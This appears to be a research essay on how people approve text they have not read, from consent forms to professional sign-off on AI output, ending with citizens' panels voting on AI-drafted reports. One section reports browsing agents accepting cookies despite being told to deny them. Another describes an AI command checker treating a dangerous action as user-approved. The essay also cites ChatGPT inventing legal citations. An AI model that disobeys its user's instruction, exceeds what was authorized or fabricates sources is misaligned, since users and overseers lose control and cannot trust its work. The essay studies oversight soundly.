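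These participants knew they would have to answer questions about what they saw and would earn about 10 pence for each correct answer. Even so, five in six of those who saw the ordinary button didn't open the policy. The reward was small, but most people signing up to a real website get nothing for reading.

The group that saw the "5 min read" tag scored 13.7% higher on the quiz than the group with the ordinary button. The group that saw the last-chance warning scored 19.7% higher, despite opening the policy less often than the "5 min read" group. Scores also differed among people who never opened the policy, although nothing on the buttons could have helped them answer. The Behavioural Insights Team couldn't explain this and suggests that chance may have played a part. The opening rates from this experiment are therefore much more reliable than the quiz scores.

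Both notes described the document as a short read. Nobody in these experiments saw a label such as "15 min read" or "3 hour read", and an accurate label on a very long document might well discourage people from reading it.

Showing the document on the page appears to get far more people to look at it than any note beside a link. In the jacket experiment, where people had to scroll through the terms, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them. But the European Commission's research summary, *Study on consumers’ attitudes towards online Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (2016), points out that nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same measure. The 9.4% is a count of clicks, while the 77.9% is self-reported.

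### A shorter consent form in an HIV trial

Patients have more at stake than online shoppers. A study within START, an international clinical trial that compared starting HIV treatment early with deferring it, tested whether a shorter consent form helps them.

In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 77 trial sites to use a standard consent form and 77 to use a concise one. They assigned whole sites rather than individual patients so that staff wouldn't have to handle both forms. The standard template had 5,927 words and would take about 25 minutes to read at average speed. The concise one had 1,821 words and would take just under eight minutes. It contained all the required information, but with less repetition and more tables and bullet points.

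Right after signing a standard or concise consent form, 4,229 people answered a survey. The main question was how the researchers would decide who got early treatment and who got deferred treatment, and the correct answer was at random, like flipping a coin. At sites with the standard form, 82.0% got it right, compared with 80.2% at sites with the concise form. After Grady and colleagues adjusted for differences between sites, the concise group scored 0.75 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points lower to 5 points higher.

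Scores on the full set of 16 questions did not differ between the groups, with a median of 13 in both. The two groups were also equally satisfied with the consent process. The clearest difference was that 19.2% of the standard group called the form too long, compared with 10.7% of the concise group.

Cutting about 4,100 words from the form did not measurably reduce participants' understanding overall, although some people had worried that shorter forms would. Asian participants scored 1.2 points lower with the concise form, but this may be a chance result because the researchers examined several subgroups.

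It is less clear why the shorter form didn't help, but one likely reason is that patients learned about the trial from staff. At nearly half the sites, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining it. Around 81% of all participants understood that chance would decide their treatment, well above the average that Nguyen and colleagues found across clinical trials.

Another possibility is that patients read only a small part of either form. The researchers didn't time them, so the results can't confirm this or rule it out.

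The language also changed little, from a grade 10.3 reading level in the standard form to grade 9.2 in the concise one. In the formula that Grady and colleagues used, cutting about three words from the average sentence would have the same effect. They had wanted to simplify the text further, but sponsors and review committees worried about meeting regulations and giving patients too little information. START is therefore a strong test of shortening the form in a setting where staff explain the study, but a weak test of plain language.

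Participants' education and whether their site mailed the form in advance mattered more than which form they received. Among people who hadn't finished high school, 73% answered the main question correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86.0% answered correctly, compared with 77.9% at other sites. Sites chose whether to mail the form, so this difference may partly reflect better-organized staff. Still, the result is promising, and mailing a form early costs very little.

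### Summaries that pick out the key facts

A summary differs from a shorter document because its author has decided which few facts matter most. Summaries have improved quiz scores much more than shorter documents have.

In another of the Behavioural Insights Team's experiments, 1,812 people bought a T-shirt from an invented retailer. Those who saw only a link to the terms answered an average of 3.4 out of eight questions correctly. Those who also saw a short summary of four key terms answered about 4.6 correctly, compared with 4.3 for those who saw the full terms in a scrolling box on the page.

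Most of the improvement came from questions about the four key terms, where people who saw a summary scored 81% higher than people who saw only the link. On the remaining questions they did no worse than the link group, and they were no less likely to open the full terms. But the group with the scrolling box did best on those remaining questions, scoring 14.8% higher than the link group. A summary seems better for teaching the facts its author has chosen, while the full text helps a little with everything else.

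The Behavioural Insights Team's literature review for the same project describes two similar tests. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority designed a summary box for retail websites and tested it on 100 people. In the United States, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed some of their 1,484 participants a warning box listing the five most unexpected practices in a company's privacy policy.

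The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly in each study. The quizzes weren't equally difficult, so only scores within the same row can be usefully compared.

| Test | What changed | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elshout and colleagues | 1,990 words cut to 310 | 43% | 46% |
| Grady and colleagues (median) | 5,927 words cut to 1,821 | 81% | 81% |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Summary of four key terms added | 42% | 57% |
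| Danish authority | Summary box | 69% | 93% |
| Ben-Shahar and Chilton | Warning box with five practices | under 20% | 31% |

The bottom three rows show larger gains than the top two, and Plaut and Bartlett's summary of the iTunes terms fits the same pattern. This is probably because the summaries contained many of the answers to the quiz. The scores therefore overstate how well the summaries convey a whole document, but most readers need only the few facts that could change their decision. A summary can provide those only if its writer knows which they are and is willing to include them.

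How the summary is presented matters too. In an experiment with an invented price comparison site, the Behavioural Insights Team put the key points of a privacy policy under seven headings that expanded when clicked. The page looked shorter, but reading all the points took seven clicks. People scored 4.2% lower than with an ordinary paragraph, a difference that could be due to chance. Short explanations that popped up while people typed in their details raised scores by 8.9%.

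Simplifying the language can also help, though the evidence comes from small studies. In one with 48 people, legal documents with simpler words and sentences were easier to understand than the originals. In another, with 52 people aged 60 and over, researchers rewrote four documents about social services. Rewriting them for a better readability score didn't improve understanding of any of them. People did better only on a document that skilled writers had simplified using their own judgment.

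### Whether a clearer document changes the decision

Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested whether a simpler privacy policy would change what people do. Participants dealt with an invented company that asked for sensitive personal information and whose policy stated that it would handle the information irresponsibly. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, people shared their information at similar rates whether they saw an ordinary policy, a simplified one or a warning box.

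The warning didn't work. Even the people who saw the warning box answered only 1.53 of five questions correctly on average, so most of them still knew little about what the company planned to do. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of what people would have done if they had understood the warning, and it doesn't establish that they don't care what happens to their data.

A laboratory experiment that Good and colleagues published in 2007 had a very different result. Its 222 participants were installing programs that came with adware, software that shows advertisements and sometimes spies on the user. Of those who could read only the long license agreement, 17% canceled the installation, compared with 56% of those who saw a short summary first. Of those who saw the summary after installing, 62% removed the program.

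The type of threat may explain some of the difference. Spyware is a concrete nuisance, and canceling an installation gets rid of it at once. Careless handling of personal data may cause harm years later or not at all. The two experiments were also run about a decade apart, with different kinds of participants and different tasks, so it's hard to be sure.

The flat acceptance rates for NovaTrend's terms don't settle the question either. The terms were fairly ordinary, so even someone who understood them perfectly would have had little reason to refuse. A clearer document should change decisions only when it reveals something people object to. There is a hint of this in the price comparison experiment. People who saw the key points of the privacy policy with icons understood it slightly better, but they trusted the company less and were less interested in its product. The Behavioural Insights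 Team suggests they may have better understood that the company could make money from their data.

### How much text fits into 35 seconds

Shortening a document could matter even if people don't spend any more time on it, because the same number of seconds covers a larger share of a shorter text. Parfenova and colleagues' participants, for instance, spent an average of about 35 seconds on a consent form, regardless of its length. At 250 words per minute, slightly faster than average, 35 seconds is enough for

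$$\frac{35}{60} \times 250 \approx 146 \text{ words}$$

That is about half of a 300-word text, but only 1.5% of a 10,000-word one.

This is an inference, because nobody in these studies saw the same document at both lengths. It also assumes that people spend a fixed time on a document and read for all of it.

People spent more time on longer versions of NovaTrend's terms, but time grew much more slowly than length. The longest version had more than six times as many words as the shortest, and people spent nearly twice as long on it (69 seconds against 36). A little of the extra time was scrolling, since people who said they read nothing spent 18 seconds on the longest version and 13 on the shortest. At 250 words per minute, the average visit was long enough to read 48% of the shortest version and 14% of the longest.

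In those results, each doubling of length added about 28% to the average time. If that pattern continued, people would spend about two minutes on a 10,000-word document, enough to read roughly 5% of it. That is much longer than the documents Elshout and colleagues tested, but NameDrop's terms provide a rough check. By the same pattern, older adults would have spent about 93 seconds on the 4,741-word version they saw, but they spent 81. The students spent 51 seconds on a slightly shorter version, well below the prediction, so 5% may be too high. A few slow readers also pull up the averages, so the typical person probably reads less.

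People don't always read a consent form, even when they have time to. Perrault and McCullock tested a 71-word form in a study of 429 people. Reading it would take about 18 seconds, too little time to be a good excuse for skipping it, yet about a third of the participants did not know one basic fact, and nobody asked for more information.

A randomized experiment could test the inference that people give a document a nearly fixed amount of attention, whatever its length. Researchers could give people versions of the same document with 300, 3,000 and 10,000 words, and measure how long they spend on it and how much they understand. The inference would be mistaken if people spent roughly ten times as long on the 3,000-word version as on the 300-word one. It would also be doubtful if people knew facts from the end of the longest version as well as facts from its beginning, provided they couldn't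 have guessed them.

The attention people give a document varies by setting. Rowbotham and colleagues' volunteers, who expected a test the next day, spent far longer on their form. The 35-second figure comes from people who expected no such test, so it is a poor guide to how long someone will read when another person will check what they learned.

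## How people sign off on text and recommendations produced by machines

Programmers, doctors and insurance reviewers now approve machine-prepared work as part of their jobs. Unlike someone joining a social network, they have trained for the job and may have to answer for the result. The best experiment suggests that they still let most dangerous items through when requests are short, frequent and alike. People seem to treat longer drafts differently, and often reject or rewrite them.

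### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it first shows the command and asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful ran whether or not the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it.

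Every tester saw a command they should have refused, so the result doesn't depend on how safe ordinary commands are. Chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would produce that decline, and repeated consent dialogs seem to build a similar habit. But people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so the long sessions may have included a larger share of careless testers.

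The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code. Some may have recognized the command and assumed it could do no harm there, much as NameDrop's users may have taken the kidney clause for a joke. Programmers whose own files are at risk may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch nearly four times as many to reach half.

The experiment was designed to compare human testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the commands instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so asking them to approve whatever auto mode had already passed would have added very little protection.

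Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 risky actions taken from real sessions at the company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission for a forced overwrite the user had never mentioned. Anthropic still recommends that people review the commands themselves when the work affects critical systems.

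### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's earlier post reported an approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 it was 97%. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

Suppose that a signer never refuses a good item. Then

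$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - b \times k$$

where *b* is the share of items that deserve refusal and *k* is the share of those that the signer catches. The table shows the approval rates of three signers. One catches every bad item, one catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, and one never looks.

| Share of items that deserve refusal | Catches all | Catches 13.6% | Never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
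| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 95.9% | 100% |

If only 1% of items deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer's approval rate is just one percentage point lower than that of someone who approves everything unread. Anthropic believes that most prompts are for safe, routine commands, but it gives no figure for the share that deserved refusal. If that share is around 1%, users who refuse 3% are refusing more than they need to for safety, presumably because they sometimes want the job done another way. A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with both careful and careless review, and the planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness.

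The 97% approval rate also leaves out everything that users have told the program not to ask about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

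Claude Code can also present a plan, and users reject 39% of those. A plan is much closer to a report of recommendations than a single command is. The figure shows that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything the program presents. It doesn't show that they read the plans to the end or rejected the right ones, since rejecting a plan may be an easy way to ask for changes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

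### Doctors and the notes they sign

Approval rates are more informative for clinical notes, because a large share of the drafts contain errors. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check and sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit that put three commercial scribes through the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The share was 24.8% when excluding invented identity details and dates, which a patient's record would normally supply.

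The most common failures involved allergies and medication. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. If her patients resembled those in the audit, a doctor who signed every draft unchanged would sign a flawed note between a quarter and a third of the time.

Reviewers can remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. This is the strongest evidence that human review is more than a formality. Errors made by AI scribes may be harder to catch, however, because speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks out of place, while an AI scribe can use ordinary medical prose to describe an examination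 that never happened.

Careful editing also takes time. In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, they made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in scribes' notes. Even a doctor who reads closely can find an omission only by comparing the note with what she remembers of the conversation.

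Using another AI system to check the notes doesn't yet solve the problem. Fox and colleagues had AI checkers score pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight checker designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

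Doctors differ widely in how much AI-written documentation they say they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they correct nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less.

If the scribes used by that 16% produce flawed notes as often as those in the audit, these doctors are leaving most of the flawed notes uncorrected. Some of that may be sensible, since about half of the users called the errors insignificant or minor and thought they didn't affect care. But doctors can judge only the errors they notice. These are also self-reports, and people tend to exaggerate how carefully they check documents.

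### Drafts that doctors mostly ignore

Clinicians at Stanford Health Care use few of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, of which clinicians had used 132, or 8.4%. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft.

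That difference suggests that clinicians picked out the better drafts. The error counts are rough, because the checker and a physician listed exactly the same errors for only half of the 100 messages they both reviewed. The counts also cover the drafts before any editing, so they don't show how many errors reached patients.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the machine-written drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them.

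A low rate of use measures attention no better than a high rate of approval does. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so a busy doctor might discard one after a glance and type two sentences of her own. The records do show that doctors don't send whatever the software offers when ignoring it takes little effort.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on a machine's recommendations to refuse payment. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that the doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

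The system behind these denials, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), is more than a decade old and far simpler than a language model. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable conditions for each test or treatment. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor, who signs the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches and saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

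An average reader can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

The time per case is more revealing than the number of denials, because ProPublica could not establish how many claims went through PxDx or how many of those the system approved. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a Cigna statement that only a small subset of services goes through the system.

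It is also unclear how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind the system, said it picked out claims that the company had a right to deny.

At least one denial was reversed on appeal. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so successful appeals would reveal few of the mistakes.

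Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

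Even if the true average were ten times longer, at 12 seconds, a doctor would have had time to compare two codes but not to read a policy. Perhaps the decision required only that comparison. If so, the doctor's signature added almost nothing to the list. It would not have protected patients if the list was wrong, or if a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

Patients sued over these denials in July 2023, and the dispute is still unsettled. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim, which was for benefits, and half of the original plaintiffs. He allowed two other claims to continue, one under federal benefits law and one under California's unfair competition law.

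By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that arguments about whether the case can go ahead as a class action run until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

### Court filings and police reports

Lawyers have also signed court filings that cite cases invented by AI. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT made up the cases and the lawyer who signed the filing did not look them up. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

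An invented citation can accidentally test whether anyone checked the text, much as a planted clause does deliberately. Hardly any lawyer would knowingly cite a case that doesn't exist, so an invented citation is strong evidence that nobody checked it. The kidney clause is harder to interpret because a reader could notice it and safely ignore it.

But we can't tell from sanctions how often lawyers sign without checking. Courts learn about an invented case only when a judge or an opponent looks it up, and a lawyer who removes one before filing leaves no public record. To calculate a meaningful rate, we would need to know how many filings were written with AI and how many invented citations their drafts contained.

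Police officers can also sign AI-drafted reports without checking them carefully, so the number of signed reports is weak evidence of how well officers check them. Researchers would need to compare the original draft and the signed version with a recording of the incident to see which errors the officer corrected and which remained.

### Paid to sign, but short of time

In some ways, professional signers are much better placed than consumers to check a document. A doctor can rewrite a note, and a programmer can refuse a command and ask for another approach, but consumers rarely have such options. Professionals also know the subject, so they are more likely to recognize a mistake if they read the text.

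The people signing off lack time for each item. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care doctors typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day. That is an average of 36 seconds per message, including any reply, and reading about 140 words would take all of it.

Programmers face even more repetition. Anthropic says they can have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Spending 20 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take more than an hour. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a programmer who saw 200 a day would have to read every prompt carefully for five days, on average, to find it.

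The cost-benefit account of why consumers don't read contracts also applies here, although an employer often decides how much reading is worthwhile. In ProPublica's reporting on Cigna, former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small bills.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could cost, so the change made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each one. Cigna made the change, and by the former employees' account the denials were nearly as automatic as the payments had been.

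Accountability should encourage people to check, but its effect depends on what they have to account for. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. They were much less likely to have to answer for mistakes, because so few patients were expected to appeal. A lawyer who cites an invented case is more likely to be caught, because the opposing lawyer wants to win and so has a good reason to look it up.

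### Consent given by browsing agents

Some people no longer see the request for approval because they use browsing agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser for them, for instance to compare prices or make a booking. When a cookie banner blocks the page, the agent has to deal with it before continuing.

Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, tested how AI agents respond to cookie banners on mock websites, in 24,120 trials with six models. With no privacy instructions, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the banner. When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4%.

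The 84.5% figure doesn't measure how often the agents went against their users' wishes, because some people are happy to accept cookies. The 14.4% figure is easier to interpret, because the agents had a clear instruction and did the opposite.

The banner's design made a large difference. The table shows the share of answered banners on which the agents accepted cookies, for six of the nine designs.

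| Banner design | No privacy instruction | Told to deny all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Options already checked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary banner | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

The banner with no option to decline is hardly a fair test of obedience. Across the other eight designs, agents told to deny cookies still accepted them about 10.5% of the time on average. Given the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 1.8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7%. All six models were well behind the best available by late 2026, so current agents may follow such instructions more reliably.

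Saito and colleagues call this "invisible consent" because the user has handed over the task and may never learn that there was a choice. Their experiments involved only agents, so they did not test how often real users notice. The problem also occurs outside mock websites. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* describes a report that found existing browser agents automatically decide how to answer cookie requests.

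Consent given by a software agent is even weaker evidence of what a user wants than a quick click, because the website can receive the same signal when the user never saw the question.

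## What the evidence predicts for approval of a long AI-drafted report

If organizers send a citizens' panel a long AI-drafted report and ask for a yes or no, most members will probably approve it without reading most of it. If the organizers also set aside an hour for reading, many more will read it. No study seems to have measured how much panel members read before a vote like this, so both forecasts rest on evidence from contracts, consent forms and the procedures of real panels.

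In an invented case, a panel of 50 randomly chosen residents has spent several weekends discussing their city's buses. An AI system has turned the notes into a 10,000-word report with 20 recommendations, and the organizers ask the members to approve it. Reading it would take 42 minutes at average speed, and between 33 and 57 minutes for most adults. The report contains one serious mistake: it recommends scrapping a night bus that the panel had agreed to keep.

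An AI system can write a report like this in minutes, but the 50 members would need about 35 hours in total to read it. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI systems that deliberate on people's behalf, makes a similar point about AI mediators. They can combine thousands of opinions faster than any human could, but human attention is still the limit because participants have to read and write for themselves.

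### How real panels approve their texts

The best-documented recent example is a French citizens' convention on how children spend their time, which covered school hours, holidays and screens. The CESE, an official assembly that represents civil society, organized it. According to its *Rapport de la Convention citoyenne sur les temps de l'enfant* (2025), 133 members met for 21 days between June and November 2025. They voted on 25 proposals one at a time, adopting 20 and rejecting five.

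CESE's *Réunion du Comité de gouvernance de la Convention citoyenne* (2025) sets out the rules for that vote. Members read individually for more than an hour, then voted on the titles of the proposals without discussing each one in the full assembly. A proposal needed 66% of the votes cast, with abstentions included in the total. If it got less than 85%, the report had to leave room for members' reservations.

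An hour was probably a little too short to read the adopted proposals. They fill 68 pages of the published report, or about 20,000 words at a guess of 300 per page, which would take around 86 minutes to read at average speed. Members already knew parts of the text, though, and the rules called for more than an hour. Nobody seems to have recorded how they used the time.

The members wrote only a short manifesto themselves. CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes*, written by the three independent guarantors who monitored the process, explains that the facilitators drafted the rest from the discussions and that members then debated and amended it. Some members questioned the facilitators' role, but the guarantors thought it was necessary in the time available. Panels were therefore approving texts written by outsiders before AI systems began to draft them.

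In the final session, members voted on the report part by part and then as a whole. The published version contains a mistake that resembles an accidental planted clause. One line in the annex on voting gives the number of adopted proposals as 25 out of 29, while the rest of the report gives 20 out of 25. Members voted to adopt the annexes, but the mistake doesn't prove that none of them had read this one. The same page describes the votes of the final session, so someone may have written it afterward, and members approved only the version they were given.

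Other panels avoid the problem by approving much less text. In EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 short proposals over four days in November 2025, without using AI. The organizers edited the wording on a large screen while the members watched. In English translation, the issues, objectives and proposals total fewer than 1,000 words, about four minutes of reading at most. Members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, but they did so three months before the date on the full report, so they were presumably rating the proposals. Their satisfaction also isn't evidence that they read the text.

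In Ireland, members of a Citizens' Assembly vote on their recommendations, and the secretariat drafts the report afterward. The published procedure doesn't include a members' vote on the finished text. A European panel of about 150 people also produced 23 separate recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* (November 2026).

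AI-assisted deliberations have mostly used short texts too. The best-known system, the Habermas Machine, is an AI mediator that writes statements meant to capture a group's common ground. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes its use in a British experiment. Groups of about five people gave their opinions, and the AI wrote four candidate statements. Participants ranked these and criticized the winner. The AI then wrote four revised versions for them to judge, and they finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

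A whole round took about 15 minutes, so even if participants had spent all of it reading at average speed, the eight statements could have averaged only about 450 words each. Success with texts of that length is weak evidence about a 10,000-word report.

The final choice between two versions is a good feature because someone who has read neither has no basis for preferring one, though they could still approve one and look like a careful reader.

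Waves, a British trial, also involves people who weren't on the panel. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, joined the first phase, which was about adult social care. Under the plan described in The MJ, a 100-person panel then develops recommendations on an AI-enhanced platform, and the organizers send the drafts back to the wider public to refine. Those people will have missed the panel's discussions, so they may read more like consumers do.

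### How a panel differs from a sign-up page

The bus report resembles terms of service in that it is long, someone else wrote it, and members have to accept or refuse it as a whole. Each member has only one vote in 50, which gives them less reason to read it than a customer has to read a contract. A customer who refuses a contract isn't bound by it, but a member who votes no changes the result only if the others are almost evenly split.

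However, panel members know much more about the subject. They remember agreeing to keep the night bus, so anyone who reads as far as the recommendation about it has a good chance of noticing the mistake. Someone reading an arbitration clause usually has nothing to compare it with.

Discussion can also make people less likely to read. Some Polish surgical patients assumed they already knew what their consent forms contained because they had talked to their doctors, and members may assume the same about the report. They would often be wrong. In France, for example, members did most of their work in groups of ten, so each person had discussed only part of the final text in detail.

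Time is probably the most important difference. DemNext's *Impact Report 2025* describes assemblies that typically meet for at least five or six days over several months and pay their members. An hour of reading fits easily into that schedule, but hardly anyone would spend an hour on a sign-up page.

Even committed members may not read documents they have no scheduled time to work on. The French convention collected position papers from local authorities, associations and unions, and organizers reminded members about them several times. CESE's guarantors observed that members didn't make full use of the papers, probably because no session was set aside for working on them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the convention resembles the bus panel more closely than any study of software licenses does.

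The power to amend should also encourage reading, as it did for Plaut and Bartlett's students. A high approval rate after several rounds of amendments may just mean that the text got better. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's statements received more approval after participants had criticized them, even after allowing for the participants' extra effort.

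A personal stake could make someone more or less likely to read the report closely. Someone who has given up several weekends may want to check the result carefully, or may not want to hold everything up on the last afternoon.

Panel members will probably read considerably more than consumers do if they have time set aside for it. Without it, the bus panel has most of the disadvantages of a sign-up page and only some of the advantages of real deliberation.

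### The chance that somebody reads

A few careful readers might be enough to protect the whole panel, much as the informed-minority theory expects a few careful customers to protect the rest. If each member independently has a chance *r* of reading the report, the chance that at least one of the 50 reads it is

$$1 - (1 - r)^{50}$$

At a reading rate of 6%, the lowest estimate for volunteers in online research, the chance of at least one reader is about 95%. At 0.2%, the rate at which software shoppers opened licenses, it is about 10%. Although both rates are low, they lead to very different chances that anyone reads.

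The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but they probably don't, because they share the same schedule. Suppose half of all panels get a quiet hour and 12% of their members read the report, while the other half are so rushed that nobody does. The average is still 6%, but the chance that a given panel has at least one reader falls from 95% to about 50%. Members may also leave the reading to one another, as people do when they expect others to check a contract.

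A reader must also notice the mistake. If 6% read and half of those spot the problem with the night bus, the chance that at least one member spots it is 78%. If only half of those who spot it would say so, the chance that the panel hears about it falls to 53%. At a reading rate of 0.2%, that chance is under 3%.

A few readers can influence a shop without saying anything, because the seller loses their business. If only one panel member reads the report and votes no without speaking up, that member loses 49 to 1. Under the French 66% rule, 18 of the 50 members would have to vote no or abstain to block the report, so three readers could not block it unless they persuaded other members.

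Persuading other members takes time and a chance to speak. In France, the reading hour was explicitly not extra time for deliberation, and the vote followed without a discussion of each proposal. Someone who found a problem during that hour could have told the people nearby, but had no allotted time to warn the whole assembly before the vote. Members could explain their reservations only after the vote, and only about proposals that had passed with less than 85%.

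Allowing 15 minutes for objections after the reading could therefore help more than getting many more people to read the report. One member who says "we agreed to keep the night bus" can inform 49 people who haven't read it, and they can check the claim on a single page.

### What an approval tells an observer

A city official who has to decide how much to trust the report knows that a member approved it, but not whether that member read it.

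Suppose that everyone approves a sound report. If the report is seriously flawed, the only people who refuse are those who read it and spot the flaw. If *r* is the share who read and *s* is the share of readers who spot the flaw, then

$$\frac{\text{chance of approval if sound}}{\text{chance of approval if flawed}} = \frac{1}{1 - r \times s}$$

If 10% of members read a flawed report and half of those readers spot the flaw, 95% of members will approve it. A member is therefore only 1.05 times as likely to approve a sound report as a flawed one. If 80% read it, the ratio is 1.67.

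If the official initially gave the report a 70% chance of being sound, one approval would raise that to 71% in the first case and 80% in the second. Even among diligent readers, a single signature is only moderately informative, because half of them still miss the flaw. Professional sign-off can be weak evidence for the same reason. If signers refuse 13.6% of bad items, as Anthropic's testers did, the ratio is about 1.16.

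The official could learn much more from all 50 votes, depending on what the organizers publish. For each possible result, the table shows its probability if the report is sound divided by its probability if the report is flawed, using the same assumptions and treating the votes as independent.

| What the official learns | 10% read | 80% read |
|---|---|---|
| One member approved | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| More than half approved | 1.00 | 1.11 |
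| At least 66% approved | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| All 50 approved | 13 | over a billion |

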